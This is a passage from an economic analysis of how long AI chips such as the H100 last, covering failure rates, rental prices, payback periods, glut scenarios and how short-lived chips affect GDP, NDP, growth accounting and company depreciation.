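This calculation treats every stop as a dead chip, but a training run can stop when a single chip makes an error, and engineers can often restart that chip and carry on. Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta counted job interruptions, and that after most memory errors the chip swaps the faulty row of memory for a spare and then needs only a restart. David Bader's estimate that 9% of chips fail each year matches the Meta calculation. Kedrosky's figure of one failure every three or four hours matches the rate of all 419 unplanned stops, including those caused by software bugs. Both figures probably overstate how fast chips die.

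Zeoli found records showing that staff replaced six chips in total at Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. His yearly rates imply that four were A100s and two were H100s.

| Site | Chips | Period | Events | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 H100s | 54 days | 220 chip-related interruptions | 9% |
| Delta | 448 A100s | 895 days | 4 replacements | 0.36% |
| Delta | 608 H100s | 146 days | 2 replacements | 0.82% |
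| Oak Ridge National Laboratory | 27,756 V100s | 5.5 years | 0.4% of chips had a serious memory error | Under 0.1% |

Errors can far outnumber replacements, as they probably did on Delta. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports 63,253 errors in 855 days on 848 of Delta's chips, all A40s and A100s. One faulty chip produced more than half of them. Six chips had memory errors of the kind in the Oak Ridge row, and the researchers think staff probably replaced them, which would again be a replacement rate of about 0.3% a year.

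Delta's A100s were in use only about half the time and its H100s only a fifth of the time, and two replacements are too few to establish a rate. Oak Ridge's chips were in use over 80% of the time, but its figure covers only one kind of fault. A commercial training cluster could well have a higher replacement rate than either. Even at 3% a year, though, five in six chips would last six years.

The evidence that heavy use wears chips out in one to three years is much weaker. Tom's Hardware traces the claim to an investor's post quoting an unnamed specialist at Alphabet, whose name the publication could not verify. Articles such as BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* still repeat it. Alphabet's own head of infrastructure said in October 2025 that its seven- and eight-year-old TPUs, the AI chips Google designs for itself, were running at full utilization. According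 to the software engineer Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that the business had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in reporting long chip lives, but they also have records of how long their chips have lasted.

Errors cost money even when the chip survives. Cui and colleagues simulated a month-long training job on 800 chips and found that it needed 160 spare chips if recovering from each failure took 40 minutes, but only about 40 if recovery took five minutes. Unreliable chips therefore make computing more expensive from the start, regardless of how long they last.

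### When cloud companies retire chips

Cloud companies have kept their chips for a long time. By Zeoli's count, Microsoft and Google both retired the K80 after about seven years, Microsoft retired the V100 after eight, and Google shut down its last P100s in September 2026, after nine. None of these chips was retired because it had stopped working.

These ages are counted from each model's launch, but owners keep buying a model for years afterward. Nvidia made A100s until 2024, according to Goedecke, so some "six-year-old" A100s were only about two in 2026. Retirement dates also depend on the owner and the supplier. MBI Deep Dives' *Why I don't worry (as much) about big tech's depreciation schedule* records that Microsoft announced it would retire its P100 machines in 2023, three years before Google retired its own. In August 2025, Nvidia dropped the V100's generation from new versions of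 CUDA, the software that programs use to run on its chips, and Microsoft retired its V100s the next month.

Retirement at best marks the end of a chip's economic life in the loose sense, when it no longer covers its running costs. It is little evidence of whether the chip earned back its purchase price. Suppose an owner pays $40,000 for a chip that turns out to rent for only $1 an hour, is rented 70% of the time and costs 40 cents per rented hour to run. The chip earns about $3,700 a year after running costs, so the owner keeps it. After nine years it has earned $33,000, and the owner has lost $7,000 before counting any return on the money.

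Retiring a chip early also doesn't prove that it was a bad purchase. Where power is scarce, an owner may replace a chip that is still profitable with a better one.

Claims that old chips are fully used have the same weakness, because owners can keep chips busy by cutting the rent. Nvidia told investors in November 2025 that cloud providers were sold out, according to VectorShift, a website that summarises earnings calls. Only a month earlier, one-year contracts for the H100 had fallen to their lowest price.

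### The H100's rent since 2023

Rents are better evidence of economic life in the strict sense, because they show what the owner earns. No single public series covers the H100's whole history, so the next table combines several. The figures up to March 2026 come from Zeoli, except for the December range, which comes from an endnote in Brightman and covers the Silicon Data index and hyperscalers' on-demand rates. Later figures come from Zeoli, 정 and two EconoTimes articles, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

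| Date | Rent per hour | Kind of price |
|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | Over $8 | Market rate during the first shortage |
| Mid-2024 | $4.77 | Average of short-term rates |
| Early 2025 | $3.60 | Average of short-term rates |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract |
| December 2025 | $2–3 | Index and hyperscaler rates |
| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract |
| Early August 2026 | $2.69 | Ornn, a trading platform for computing |
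| 7 September 2026 | $3.28 | Ornn |
| 14 September 2026 | $2.75 | Index of short-term rates |
| 16 October 2026 | $2.74 | Index of completed rentals |
| Mid-October 2026 | $3.53 | Median advertised rate |
| 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | Implied price |

Only changes within one series are reliable. One-year contract prices rose by 38% between October 2025 and March 2026. Ornn's price rose by 22% in a month, but much of that increase may have been noise, because another index was more than 50 cents lower a week after Ornn's September reading.

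The two October prices differ by 79 cents. The lower one covers completed rentals from neoclouds and gives more weight to large rentals, while the higher one is the midpoint of 36 advertised rates. Large customers rarely pay the advertised rate, so the completed rentals are a better guide to what owners earn.

Other old chips became more expensive too. CoreWeave reported rising prices for A100s, H100s and H200s in a single quarter. Fluence (2026), which sells cloud computing, tracked 22 chip models and found that 17 cost more to rent in November than a year earlier.

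Nvidia reportedly went further on its November 2026 earnings call. According to an automatically generated DoNews item, *英伟达GPU租赁价普涨，B300上涨超60%，中国算力获取承压* (2026), the company said customers were renewing multi-year contracts for Hopper chips, the family that includes the H100 and H200, at twice the original price.

That is hard to reconcile with the H100's rent. If a renewal at $2.95 was double the old price, the old price was below $1.50, less than the lowest one-year rate in the table. Some long contracts may have been that cheap, but contracts from the 2023 shortage surely were not. The claim fits the H200 better, since its rent reached $6.88 in late November, but it is weak evidence about Hopper chips in general.

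### Brightman's fourth year

Brightman's estimate of a three-year life relies on H100 rents falling from near $8 in 2024 to below $1 in early 2026. The 2026 figure is a spot price, which owners charge for spare hours sold at short notice, and it is far below every other price from that period. By March, one-year contracts cost $2.35 and on-demand capacity had sold out.

The difference is large enough to turn his fourth-year loss into a profit. That loss is about 85 cents for each hour he assumes customers rent the chip. If he used a rent of just under $1 an hour, the chip would have broken even at about $1.85. At $2.35, it would have made a profit of around $2,600 after covering depreciation and a return on the money invested. At the low of $1.70, it would have made only a small loss.

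Brightman also seems to date the peak too late. Zeoli dates the $8 rents to the summer of 2023 and puts the H100 at $4.77 by the middle of 2024. Brightman therefore overstates the chip's earnings in its second year and understates them in its fourth, which makes the decline look steeper than it was. His test is sound, and a three-year life would be about right if rents dropped below $1.85 and stayed there, but they did not do so in 2026.

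### Why the purchase date matters

Zeoli estimated the cash an H100 would bring in for an owner who bought it in the second half of 2023 for $40,000, a price that includes a share of the server, network and storage. He assumed the chip would be busy 70% of the time, cost 40 cents an hour to run, and earn $2.35 an hour from its fourth year. By these assumptions, it brings in about $101,000 over six years after running costs, half of it in the first two years.

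The next table shows the same yearly figures applied to later buyers, on the assumption that they also paid $40,000, though some may have paid less.

| Bought in the second half of | Cash in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Time to recover $40,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $32,500 | $17,800 | $14,700 | 1.4 years |
| 2024 | $17,800 | $14,700 | $12,000 | 2.6 years |
| 2025 | $14,700 | $12,000 | $12,000 | 3.1 years |

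The 2023 buyer made a good investment whether the chip lasts three years or six. The 2025 buyer takes in $38,700 over three years, which is a loss, or about $75,000 over six if rents hold. So the dispute over lifespan matters much more for the last H100s than for the first, and it will matter for today's chips if their rents fall in the same way.

### Old and new chips on the same day

The recovery in H100 rents doesn't mean the chip has stopped ageing. 정 attributes the rise to companies that could not get enough of Nvidia's newer chips and rented H100s instead. Demand evidently grew faster than supply, even though supply was growing very fast at the time. Nvidia reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for its latest quarter, up 110% in a year, and its newest platform brought in $20 billion in its first quarter on sale (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin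 generates $20 billion*).

A shortage raises the rental price of every chip, so comparing old and new chips on the same day largely removes the shortage's effect. The September prices below come from Ornn and the November prices come from a different kind of series, so changes between the two dates mean little.

| Chip | Early September | Share of B200 rent | Late November | Share of B200 rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
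| H100 | $3.28 | 49% | $2.95 | 31% |
| H200 | $4.56 | 68% | $6.88 | 72% |
| B200 | $6.75 | 100% | $9.52 | 100% |
| B300 | – | – | $10.85 | 114% |

The B200 reached customers roughly two years after the H100. If the H100 now earns 49% as much as the B200, its relative earnings have fallen about 30% a year. If it earns 31% as much, they have fallen about 44% a year. The two chips cost broadly similar amounts. Zeoli's H100 cost $40,000 in 2023, and the Bank of Italy economists priced an Nvidia rack of the B200's generation at about $42,000 per chip. A dollar spent on an H100 therefore earns a third to a half as much today as a dollar spent on a B200.

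Customers seem to be paying for room to hold large models as well as for speed, and better software alone cannot give an older chip that room. The H200 has essentially the same processor as the H100 but more and faster memory, and in November it rented for more than twice as much.

Amazon charged $4.10 an hour for the older A100 in 2020. By September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58, a fall of about 18% a year by Zeoli's calculation. Some of that fall may come from comparing different kinds of seller, since Fluence found that hyperscalers list chips at nearly twice the price of specialised clouds. At around $1.30 an hour, the A100 earned a fifth as much as the B200 in September. The A100 is about four and a half years older, so it has lost roughly 30% a year relative to the B200, a rate similar to the H100's.

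The A100's own rent fell more slowly than its relative value because rents for the best chips went up. In an invented example, a new chip rents for $6 an hour and an old one for $3. A year later, a shortage has pushed the new chip's rent to $10, and the old chip earns $3.50. Its owner earns more than before, although the chip's rent has fallen from 50% to 35% of the new chip's, a 30% loss of relative value. If the shortage ends and the new chip goes back to $6, the old one will earn $2.10 at the same 35%.

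If rents for the newest chips stayed level, a chip that lost 30% of its earning power each year would bring in about three quarters of its six-year revenue in the first three years. At 18% a year, the share would be a little under two thirds. At either rate, the chip would still earn revenue in years four to six, but well short of the half that six-year straight-line depreciation might suggest.

Contract prices give a rough idea of how fast the market expects rents to fall. Fluence found that a three-year commitment cut the median price by 48%. Part of that discount is for guaranteed use. If a chip rented by the hour is busy 70% of the time, an owner can give a full-time customer 30% off and earn the same. The rest of the discount would make sense if both sides expected rents to fall by a little over a quarter each year. Large customers also have bargaining power, so the expected decline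 may be smaller. Some customers are willing to commit to old hardware for years, as Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports A100 contracts that run into 2029.

### What a glut would reveal

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) proposed using rents to test whether old chips have a strong second life. When it appeared that December, H100 rents had recently been at their lowest, which seemed to count against Nvidia's view that they do. A year later, high rents support that view. But rents can be high because demand for old chips is strong or because new chips are scarce, and only a period with plenty of new chips would show which.

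In autumn 2025, an H100 rented for $1.70 an hour, about four times its running costs, so its owner had good reason to keep it on. That price was slightly below the roughly $1.90 an hour that a $40,000 chip must average over six years to return 10% a year. Even then, cloud providers had apparently rented out all their capacity, so this is some evidence of what happens when prices fall, but not of what happens when there is a large surplus of chips.

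In a glut, the oldest chips would lose their profits first. Suppose a newer chip does twice the work of an H100 and costs 30 cents an hour to run, while the H100 costs 40 cents. In a mild glut, customers still need some of the H100s. Competition among H100 owners pushes the rent down to just above 40 cents an hour, so the newer chip rents for about 80 cents. In a deep glut, the newer chips can do all the work, and competition among their owners pushes their rent down towards 30 cents. An H100's work is then worth about 15 cents an hour, less than it costs to run, so its owner switches it off. Princeton CITP describes the same threshold, beyond which a working chip is worth almost nothing, whatever its book value.

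If rents fell, the value of used chips would fall by a larger percentage, because running costs would stay the same. The next table shows estimates of what a buyer could pay for an H100 with three years left, if the buyer wants a 10% return, keeps the chip busy 70% of the time and expects a constant rent.

| Rent per hour | Cash per year | What a buyer could pay |
|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | $12,000 | $29,700 |
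| $1.70 | $8,000 | $19,800 |
| $1.00 | $3,700 | $9,200 |
| $0.50 | $600 | $1,500 |

When the rent falls by 57%, from $2.35 to $1, the chip's value falls by 69%. A real sale would probably bring less than these amounts. McNulty (2026), in *Nobody knows what a used GPU cluster is worth*, explains that the value of a large cluster depends on how its owner has set it up, how well it is running and whether the engineers who know its quirks still work there. A buyer can check little of this from outside and would want a lower price to make up for the risk.

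The owners of the newest chips would still lose the most money. An H100 bought in 2023 has already earned back its price, so its owner would lose only future profit. Someone who bought a B200 in 2026 expecting a rent of $6.75, and then earned 80 cents, would have almost the whole price left to recover, even though the chip still worked perfectly.

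## What short-lived assets do to GDP and growth accounting

When a company buys a $42,000 AI chip made in its own country, GDP rises by $42,000, just as it would if the company bought $42,000 worth of railway track also made there. GDP is the value of what a country produces in a period, however long the products last. An asset's lifespan affects the depreciation that statisticians later subtract to get net domestic product (NDP), the size of the stock that steady spending can support, and how much that stock adds to growth.

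### Where chips and rented computing appear

GDP adds up consumption, investment, government spending and exports, then subtracts imports. Statisticians leave out intermediate inputs because the price of the final product already includes them. The same hour of computing therefore may or may not count toward GDP, depending on who buys it and why. Most of the examples below come from Carpinelli and colleagues.

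| Transaction | Classification | Adds directly to GDP? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon buys servers for an American data centre | Investment in equipment | Yes, apart from the imported part |
| A carmaker rents computing to run its production line | Intermediate input | No |
| OpenAI rents Amazon's computers to train a model | Investment in research and development | Yes |
| A household pays for ChatGPT | Consumption | Yes |
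| The defence department runs models on Microsoft's cloud | Government consumption | Yes |
| A foreign firm rents computers in an American data centre | Export | Yes |

The training example counts as investment only if the developer records the cost as research in its accounts. The cost is easy to misclassify because a cloud bill for building a model looks much like one for answering customers' questions. Bontadini and colleagues think statisticians now miss a substantial part of this investment. They want agencies to work out how much of companies' cloud spending goes into building lasting assets and count that part as the customer's own investment.

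For now, most of the money is in AI chips, which are easy to classify. Bontadini and his colleagues put worldwide chip sales at about $180 billion in 2025, compared with $72 billion for AI software and cloud services. They project that software and services will be larger by 2035, but they call their projections illustrative.

### The capital behind a cloud subscription

The carmaker in the table uses both Amazon's servers and its own robots, but only the robots appear in the statistics as the car industry's capital. Bontadini and colleagues call the rented part "shadow" capital. To estimate it, they divide what an industry pays each year for cloud services by the user cost of equipment, which is the amount a dollar of equipment has to earn in a year. If that amount is 37 cents for servers, a company that pays $10 million a year for computing is using about $27 million of servers.

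Statisticians record these servers as the cloud company's investment, so the national total includes them, but the accounts misstate which industries use the capital. In the United States, the share of income going to software and related research has risen sharply since 2017, but mostly in the industries that produce software. Adding other industries' cloud payments to their capital income noticeably narrowed their gap with software producers. The adjustment is rough because it includes ordinary web hosting along with AI and relies on a market research firm's estimates.

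They also expect the classification to make industries that are quickly adopting AI look less productive than they are, but it should make little difference. Suppose a firm rents an extra $10 million of computing and sells an extra $15 million of goods, with no other changes. If the computing is an intermediate input, the firm's value added (its sales minus the inputs it buys in) rises by $5 million, while its recorded labour and capital stay the same. If the computing is capital, value added rises by $15 million and capital input rises by $10 million. Either way, the productivity gain is $5 million. Wrong prices for cloud services could still bias the result.

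The 2025 revision of the System of National Accounts counts some rented computing as the customer's capital. According to Bontadini and colleagues, a long contract for dedicated hardware is now a financial lease if the customer bears the risk of operating it. Some of CoreWeave's five-year contracts might qualify as financial leases, since customers have to pay whether or not they use the chips. A software licence of a year or more is the customer's asset even when the software runs in the cloud, and data now count as a produced asset.

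The revision does not change the treatment of pay-as-you-go computing and model subscriptions. It also does not solve the problem that customers often don't know which country their computing took place in, because cloud companies constantly move work between data centres. Guidance issued in October 2025 advises statisticians to record who paid whom rather than where the computing took place.

### Why GDP counts replacement in full

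GDP measures production, and a factory that makes a replacement chip has produced just as much as one that makes an additional chip. Subtracting depreciation gives a better idea of how much a country can afford to consume.

Two hypothetical countries each produce $1,000 billion a year, consume $800 billion of it and invest the rest. One owns mostly railways, which lose $50 billion of value a year, and the other owns mostly computers, which lose $180 billion. Their GDP is the same, but net domestic product (NDP), which subtracts this depreciation, is $950 billion in the railway country and $820 billion in the computer country. NDP is the most each country could consume without letting the value of its capital fall.

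Martin Weitzman's *On the Welfare Significance of National Product in a Dynamic Economy* (1976) showed that, under certain conditions, net product equals the constant level of consumption that has the same present value as the economy's future consumption. GDP has no such interpretation. One condition for Weitzman's result is that all growth comes from capital included in the accounts. When chips improve through discoveries that aren't recorded as capital, future consumption will be higher than net product suggests.

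Obsolescence complicates the subtraction of depreciation from GDP, because an obsolete chip can still do all its old work. Arthur Pigou and Friedrich Hayek disagreed in 1941 about what it means to keep capital intact. Pigou wanted to maintain the physical stock, so he would not have deducted the loss on a machine that still worked. Hayek wanted to deduct obsolescence that owners could foresee. Official statistics are closer to Hayek's view. Net domestic product (NDP) is therefore a reasonable guide to the value of a country's chips, but it overstates how fast their capacity is shrinking.

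AI also involves two layers of short-lived capital, which can push GDP far above NDP. In an invented example, a domestic manufacturer sells a chip for $100. A cloud company rents it out for $110 over its life to a developer, who uses all the computing to build models. Customers then pay $130 to use the models, and in the end both the chip and the models are worthless. Leaving out wages and the cost of running the models, the totals over the whole period are:

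| Item | GDP | Depreciation | NDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| Models, valued at cost | $110 | $110 | $0 |
| Subscriptions | $130 | $0 | $130 |
| Total | $340 | $210 | $130 |

GDP counts the cost of the chip three times: when the cloud company buys it, as part of the cost of the models, and as part of what customers pay. NDP counts only the $130 of services that customers used. If the chip were imported, GDP would be $240 and NDP $30, because $100 of the customers' money would have gone to the foreign manufacturer.

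US depreciation reached an annual rate of $5.2 trillion at the end of 2025, according to *Consumption of Fixed Capital (COFC)*, a series in FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's database. That was about a sixth of GDP and 6.4% more than a year earlier. Depreciation of business capital alone was $3.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, up 8.9% from a year earlier, according to FRED's *Domestic Business; Consumption of Fixed Capital, Equipment, Software, and Structures*. Both figures predate an annual revision in September 2026.

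Part of the increase reflects higher prices. Adjusted for prices, private depreciation grew at an annual rate of 4.4% in early 2026, up from 3.2% a year before (FRED, *Real Consumption of Fixed Capital*). Fixed investment has been growing faster, at an annual rate of 12% in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Chinese news report on the American figures (牛, 2026, *美国三季度GDP增速大幅上修至4.3% AI投资成经济增长核心引擎*). Net investment is therefore very probably still rising. None of these series separates AI equipment from everything else.

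Statisticians apply their own depreciation rate to each type of asset rather than using company accounts, so the argument over whether chips last three years or six doesn't affect GDP, though it could affect NDP. If they assumed that a $500 billion stock of AI servers lost 30% of its value a year when the true figure was 45%, they would overstate NDP by $75 billion, or about a quarter of 1%.

### $100 billion a year for ever

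Suppose a country spends $100 billion every year, indefinitely, on one kind of asset. The stock grows until yearly depreciation equals yearly spending, which happens when the stock equals $100 billion divided by the depreciation rate. At 4% a year, a plausible rate for long-lived structures, the stock levels off at $2.5 trillion. At 30%, close to the rate at which the H100 has lost earning power relative to newer chips, it levels off at $333 billion.

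If each asset earns its depreciation plus a 7% return, the long-lived stock brings in $275 billion a year (11% of its value) and the short-lived stock brings in $123 billion (37%). Each owner needs $100 billion of that to replace what has worn out or become obsolete, which leaves $175 billion from the long-lived stock and $23 billion from the short-lived stock.

The long-lived stock takes a very long time to get that far. The next table shows the yearly income from each stock, in billions of dollars, after a given number of purchases.

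| Purchases so far | Stock at 4% | Income | After depreciation | Stock at 30% | Income | After depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 11 | 7 | 100 | 37 | 7 |
| 5 | 462 | 51 | 32 | 277 | 103 | 19 |
| 15 | 1,145 | 126 | 80 | 332 | 123 | 23 |
| No end | 2,500 | 275 | 175 | 333 | 123 | 23 |

For the first 14 years, the short-lived equipment brings in more income before depreciation than the long-lived assets, so it adds more to GDP. Once depreciation is subtracted, the long-lived assets bring in more from the second year on. Policymakers who looked only at GDP could therefore believe for more than a decade that chips were the better choice.

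The example shows how little a given yearly budget accumulates when the assets are short-lived. After a few years, the whole $100 billion goes to replacing old equipment. This doesn't make short-lived assets the worse choice, because every dollar earns 7% in both cases. The long-lived stock ends up larger because savers have put more into it. By the fifth year, the short-lived equipment earns enough to pay for its own replacement, while the long-lived programme needs outside money for more than a decade.

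### How growth accounting weights a short-lived asset

Growth accounting divides the growth of output into the parts that come from more labour, more capital and a remainder called total factor productivity. Economists measure capital by the services it provides in a year rather than by its price, and they use the user cost as the value of those services. The contribution of one kind of asset is:

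contribution to growth = user cost per dollar of stock × increase in the stock ÷ output

A dollar of chips with a user cost of 37 cents therefore gets more than three times the weight of a dollar of structures with a user cost of 11 cents. Chips get more weight because an asset that will soon lose its value has to deliver its services quickly, or nobody would buy it. The higher weight doesn't mean that chips are better.

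The next table applies the formula to the $100 billion programme in a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's. The figures are percentage points of growth in each year. The last column shows the case where the chips never wear out and lose 30% of their value a year only because equally powerful new ones get cheaper.

| Year | Loses 4% a year | Loses 30% through wear | Loses 30% through obsolescence |
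|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.03 | Under 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 20 | 0.02 | Under 0.01 | 0.12 |

If chips wear out, flat spending soon only replaces them. Output stays about 0.4% higher than it would have been, but growth returns to its old rate. If chips become obsolete without wearing out, the old ones keep working and every purchase adds computing power. Flat spending can then raise growth for as long as chip makers keep improving their products. The owners still earn just $123 billion a year, because customers get the rest of the gain.

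Real AI chips are probably closer to the last column, since few of them break and they lose value mainly because newer chips come out. They won't match it exactly, because owners eventually switch old chips off.

The last column also assumes that people keep spending the same amount on computing as it gets cheaper. Evidence from Bontadini and his colleagues suggests that they may not. The researchers studied how nine industries in twelve countries responded to changes in the prices of labour and several kinds of capital between 1998 and 2019. Firms used more of whatever became cheaper, but not enough to keep its share of their costs from falling. In a simulation where the price of computers, communications equipment and software fell by 10% a year, their share of costs reached zero within 30 years. As that share shrinks, so does their weight in the growth formula. The data predate the AI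 boom, however, and the researchers accept that AI could change how firms combine people and machines.

Statisticians need quality-adjusted prices to tell obsolescence from wear. If a new chip costs the same as last year's and does 40% more work, they should record 40% more real investment. Official statistics have no such price index for AI models. Bontadini and colleagues built an experimental one from 19 model releases between March 2023 and March 2026. The price of a token fell by about 25% a year, or by about 39% after adjustment for capability, with a plausible range of 14 to 56% for the adjusted figure.

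The adjustment is questionable. It divides each price by the model's score on an index where Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets about 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, which treats GPT-5 as 15% more capable. The index's zero point is arbitrary, so that ratio means little, and a different scale would give a different rate of decline. Zhang and colleagues compared models of equal ability and found that prices fell about 70% a year.

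### Computers in the 1990s

Economists have had a similar debate about computers. American companies bought large numbers of them in the 1980s, yet productivity grew slowly. *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), by Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, offers an explanation. Computers lost value so fast that, after years of heavy buying, they made up only about 2% of the net stock of business capital. Even with a high user cost, such a small stock could add only about 0.2 percentage points a year to growth.

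Six years later the same two economists reported a very different result in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000). They found that growth in output per hour had risen by about one percentage point between the first and second halves of the decade. They attributed about two thirds of that increase to information technology, partly because companies were using much more of it and partly because computer makers had become more efficient. Computers still lost value quickly, but spending on them had surged and their quality-adjusted prices were falling faster than before.

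Karl Whelan argued in *Computers, Obsolescence, and Productivity* (2002) that official figures had understated the contribution of computer use to growth. A computer needs technicians and other support, so a company will scrap a working machine once that support costs more than the machine's output is worth. Resale prices fall in anticipation, which lowered the official measure of the computer stock even though a machine does as much work as ever until it is scrapped. Whelan's new estimates of the stock allowed for this and implied a larger effect on growth. His argument applies almost unchanged to AI chips, with electricity and maintenance in place of technicians.

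Standard forecasting models had badly underestimated the boom in equipment investment. *Explaining the Investment Boom of the 1990s* (2003), by Whelan and Stacey Tevlin, gives two reasons for the boom, both involving computers. Companies were replacing equipment faster because more of it was short-lived, and they bought much more computing capital as its cost fell. Gross investment could therefore rise much more than the capital stock did. A forecaster who applied an old average depreciation rate to AI spending today would underestimate it in the same way.

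When spending on technology fell after 2000, its contribution to productivity growth shrank, as growth accounting predicts. Oliner, Sichel and Kevin Stiroh estimated in *Explaining a Productive Decade* (2007) that growth in information technology capital added about 1.1 percentage points a year to the growth of output per hour between 1995 and 2000, and about 0.6 points between 2000 and 2006. Output per hour still grew slightly faster in the later period, because total factor productivity improved. One possible reason is that firms were still learning to make good use of what they had bought.

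Short-lived equipment can raise growth substantially for several years, as computers did in the United States in the 1990s. But part of that gain came from making the computers and their chips. Factories in Asia make most of today's AI chips, so the American gain from AI equipment may be smaller.

### Imports and the boom of 2025 and 2026

An imported server adds nothing to GDP when a company buys it. Statisticians add its price to investment, then subtract the same amount as an import because another country produced it. The Bank of Italy economists put the cost of an installation at $3 million for an imported rack and $1.5 million for land, building, power and cooling. Building it therefore adds at most $1.5 million to American GDP.

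In September 2025 the Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of the growth in American demand in the first half of that year. Other commentators concluded that AI was holding up the economy. When Carpinelli and her co-authors then subtracted technology imports, the estimated contribution of technology investment to annualised GDP growth in the first quarter fell from more than one percentage point to about 0.3.

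| 2025 | Growth in investment in computers | Growth in computer imports | Contribution of technology investment, after imports | Contribution of consumer spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 104% | 236% | 0.3 points | 0.4 points |
| Second quarter | 62% | 47% | 0.6 points | 1.7 points |
| Third quarter | 46% | 24% | 0.2 points | 2.4 points |

Over the nine months, technology investment provided about a fifth of GDP growth. The investment manager PIMCO estimated a similar contribution from AI in the first half of 2025, about half a percentage point. It noted that imports of servers and chips had risen by $180 billion since 2023, while spending on data centre buildings had risen by only about $16 billion.

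The effect has varied a lot from quarter to quarter. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that companies spent heavily on AI hardware in the last three months of 2025, but that imports offset most of the boost to GDP. Computers make up only about half of AI-related imports. The rest includes electrical equipment, networking gear and cooling systems. Apricitas' *America's $1T AI Gamble* puts real imports of computers and their parts at nearly $400 billion a year.

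Growth was much stronger by the third quarter of 2026, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, links the upward revision to AI construction, software and consumer spending. 牛 reports that investment in equipment grew at a rate of 21.8%, while trade took 3.21 points off GDP growth. Not all of that equipment or trade involved AI, but the pattern is the same as in early 2025, on a larger scale.

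Revisions make it risky to read much into any single quarter. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from an initial 3.4%. Second-quarter growth was 1.5% in *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 2nd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) and is now 2.2%. Growth in the first quarter of 2025 was −0.6% when Carpinelli and colleagues wrote and is now 0.1%. Each of these revisions is larger than any net contribution in the table.

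According to IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026), much of the upward revision to investment in the third quarter of 2026 came from software, mainly because statisticians had received new data on software prices. They had raised their estimate of how much software companies got for their money, and companies hadn't necessarily spent more than first estimated.

It is also hard to tell which investment is for AI. Epoch AI estimates data centres' share of GDP by adding its own estimate of networking equipment to official figures for computers and data centre construction. The computer figures include office laptops, and the total doesn't by itself separate American production from imports.

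### From buying chips to producing with them

An imported chip adds to GDP once it is running. If a household, a government or a foreign company buys the computing, the payment counts as final spending. If a domestic business buys it, the benefit appears in that business's output. Carpinelli and colleagues think data centres recover their cost in about a year, so they suggest that sales of computing could soon add as much to GDP as the investment itself.

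In early 2026, CoreWeave was earning about 26 cents a year for each dollar of equipment. If that is typical, $100 billion of equipment would bring in about $26 billion a year, not the $100 billion assumed above. The income would also shrink as newer chips pushed down rents, and NDP would be lower still after depreciation.

The production figures, which add up what each industry contributes instead of what buyers spend, show some sign of the second stage. Carpinelli and her colleagues found that computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services together added about 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. Both figures are slightly higher than the spending-based ones, as one would expect if installed equipment were generating sales. However, these industries also do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

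Evidence that AI makes the rest of the economy more productive is weaker. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had grown 2.1% from a year earlier, a rate at the low end of the range for the previous two years. In related research, Bontadini and colleagues attribute about half of recent American productivity growth to making and using software, including half of an acceleration that began after 2017. Most of that software had little to do with today's AI models, and the acceleration began years before ChatGPT, so one can't simply credit AI with the growth since then.

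Slow productivity growth doesn't prove that the investment has failed. Chips waiting for power produce nothing yet. Companies also spend money retraining staff and redesigning work, which statisticians mostly treat as a current cost even though it should bring benefits for years. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson showed in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021) how such spending can make productivity look too low while a new technology spreads and too high later, when the benefits arrive.

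Growth accounting can't show whether the chips were worth buying, because it normally assumes that they earn their user cost. If the US stock of AI equipment grew by $200 billion in a year, a user cost of 37% would imply $74 billion of extra output, or about a quarter of a percentage point of growth. The estimate would be the same if half of the chips stood idle. The missing output would then appear as lower total factor productivity, and nobody could tell from that figure alone whether the cause was unused chips, slow learning or something unrelated to AI.

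## What short-lived assets do to profits, cash flow and debt

If a company buys $100 billion of servers, depreciation reduces its profit by $16.7 billion a year with a six-year accounting life and $33.3 billion a year with a three-year one. Either way, the company has already spent the cash, and the charges eventually add up to $100 billion. The longer life moves half the cost from the first three years to the next three.

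While spending grows, depreciation charges lag far behind it. The next table shows an invented company that buys servers on the first day of each year, with all figures in billions of dollars.

| Year | Spending | Charge, six-year life | Charge, three-year life | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 4.2 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 25.0 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 100 | 29.2 | 58.3 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 100 | 45.8 | 83.3 | 37.5 |
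| 5 | 100 | 62.5 | 100.0 | 37.5 |
| 6 | 100 | 79.2 | 100.0 | 20.8 |
| 7 | 100 | 91.7 | 100.0 | 8.3 |
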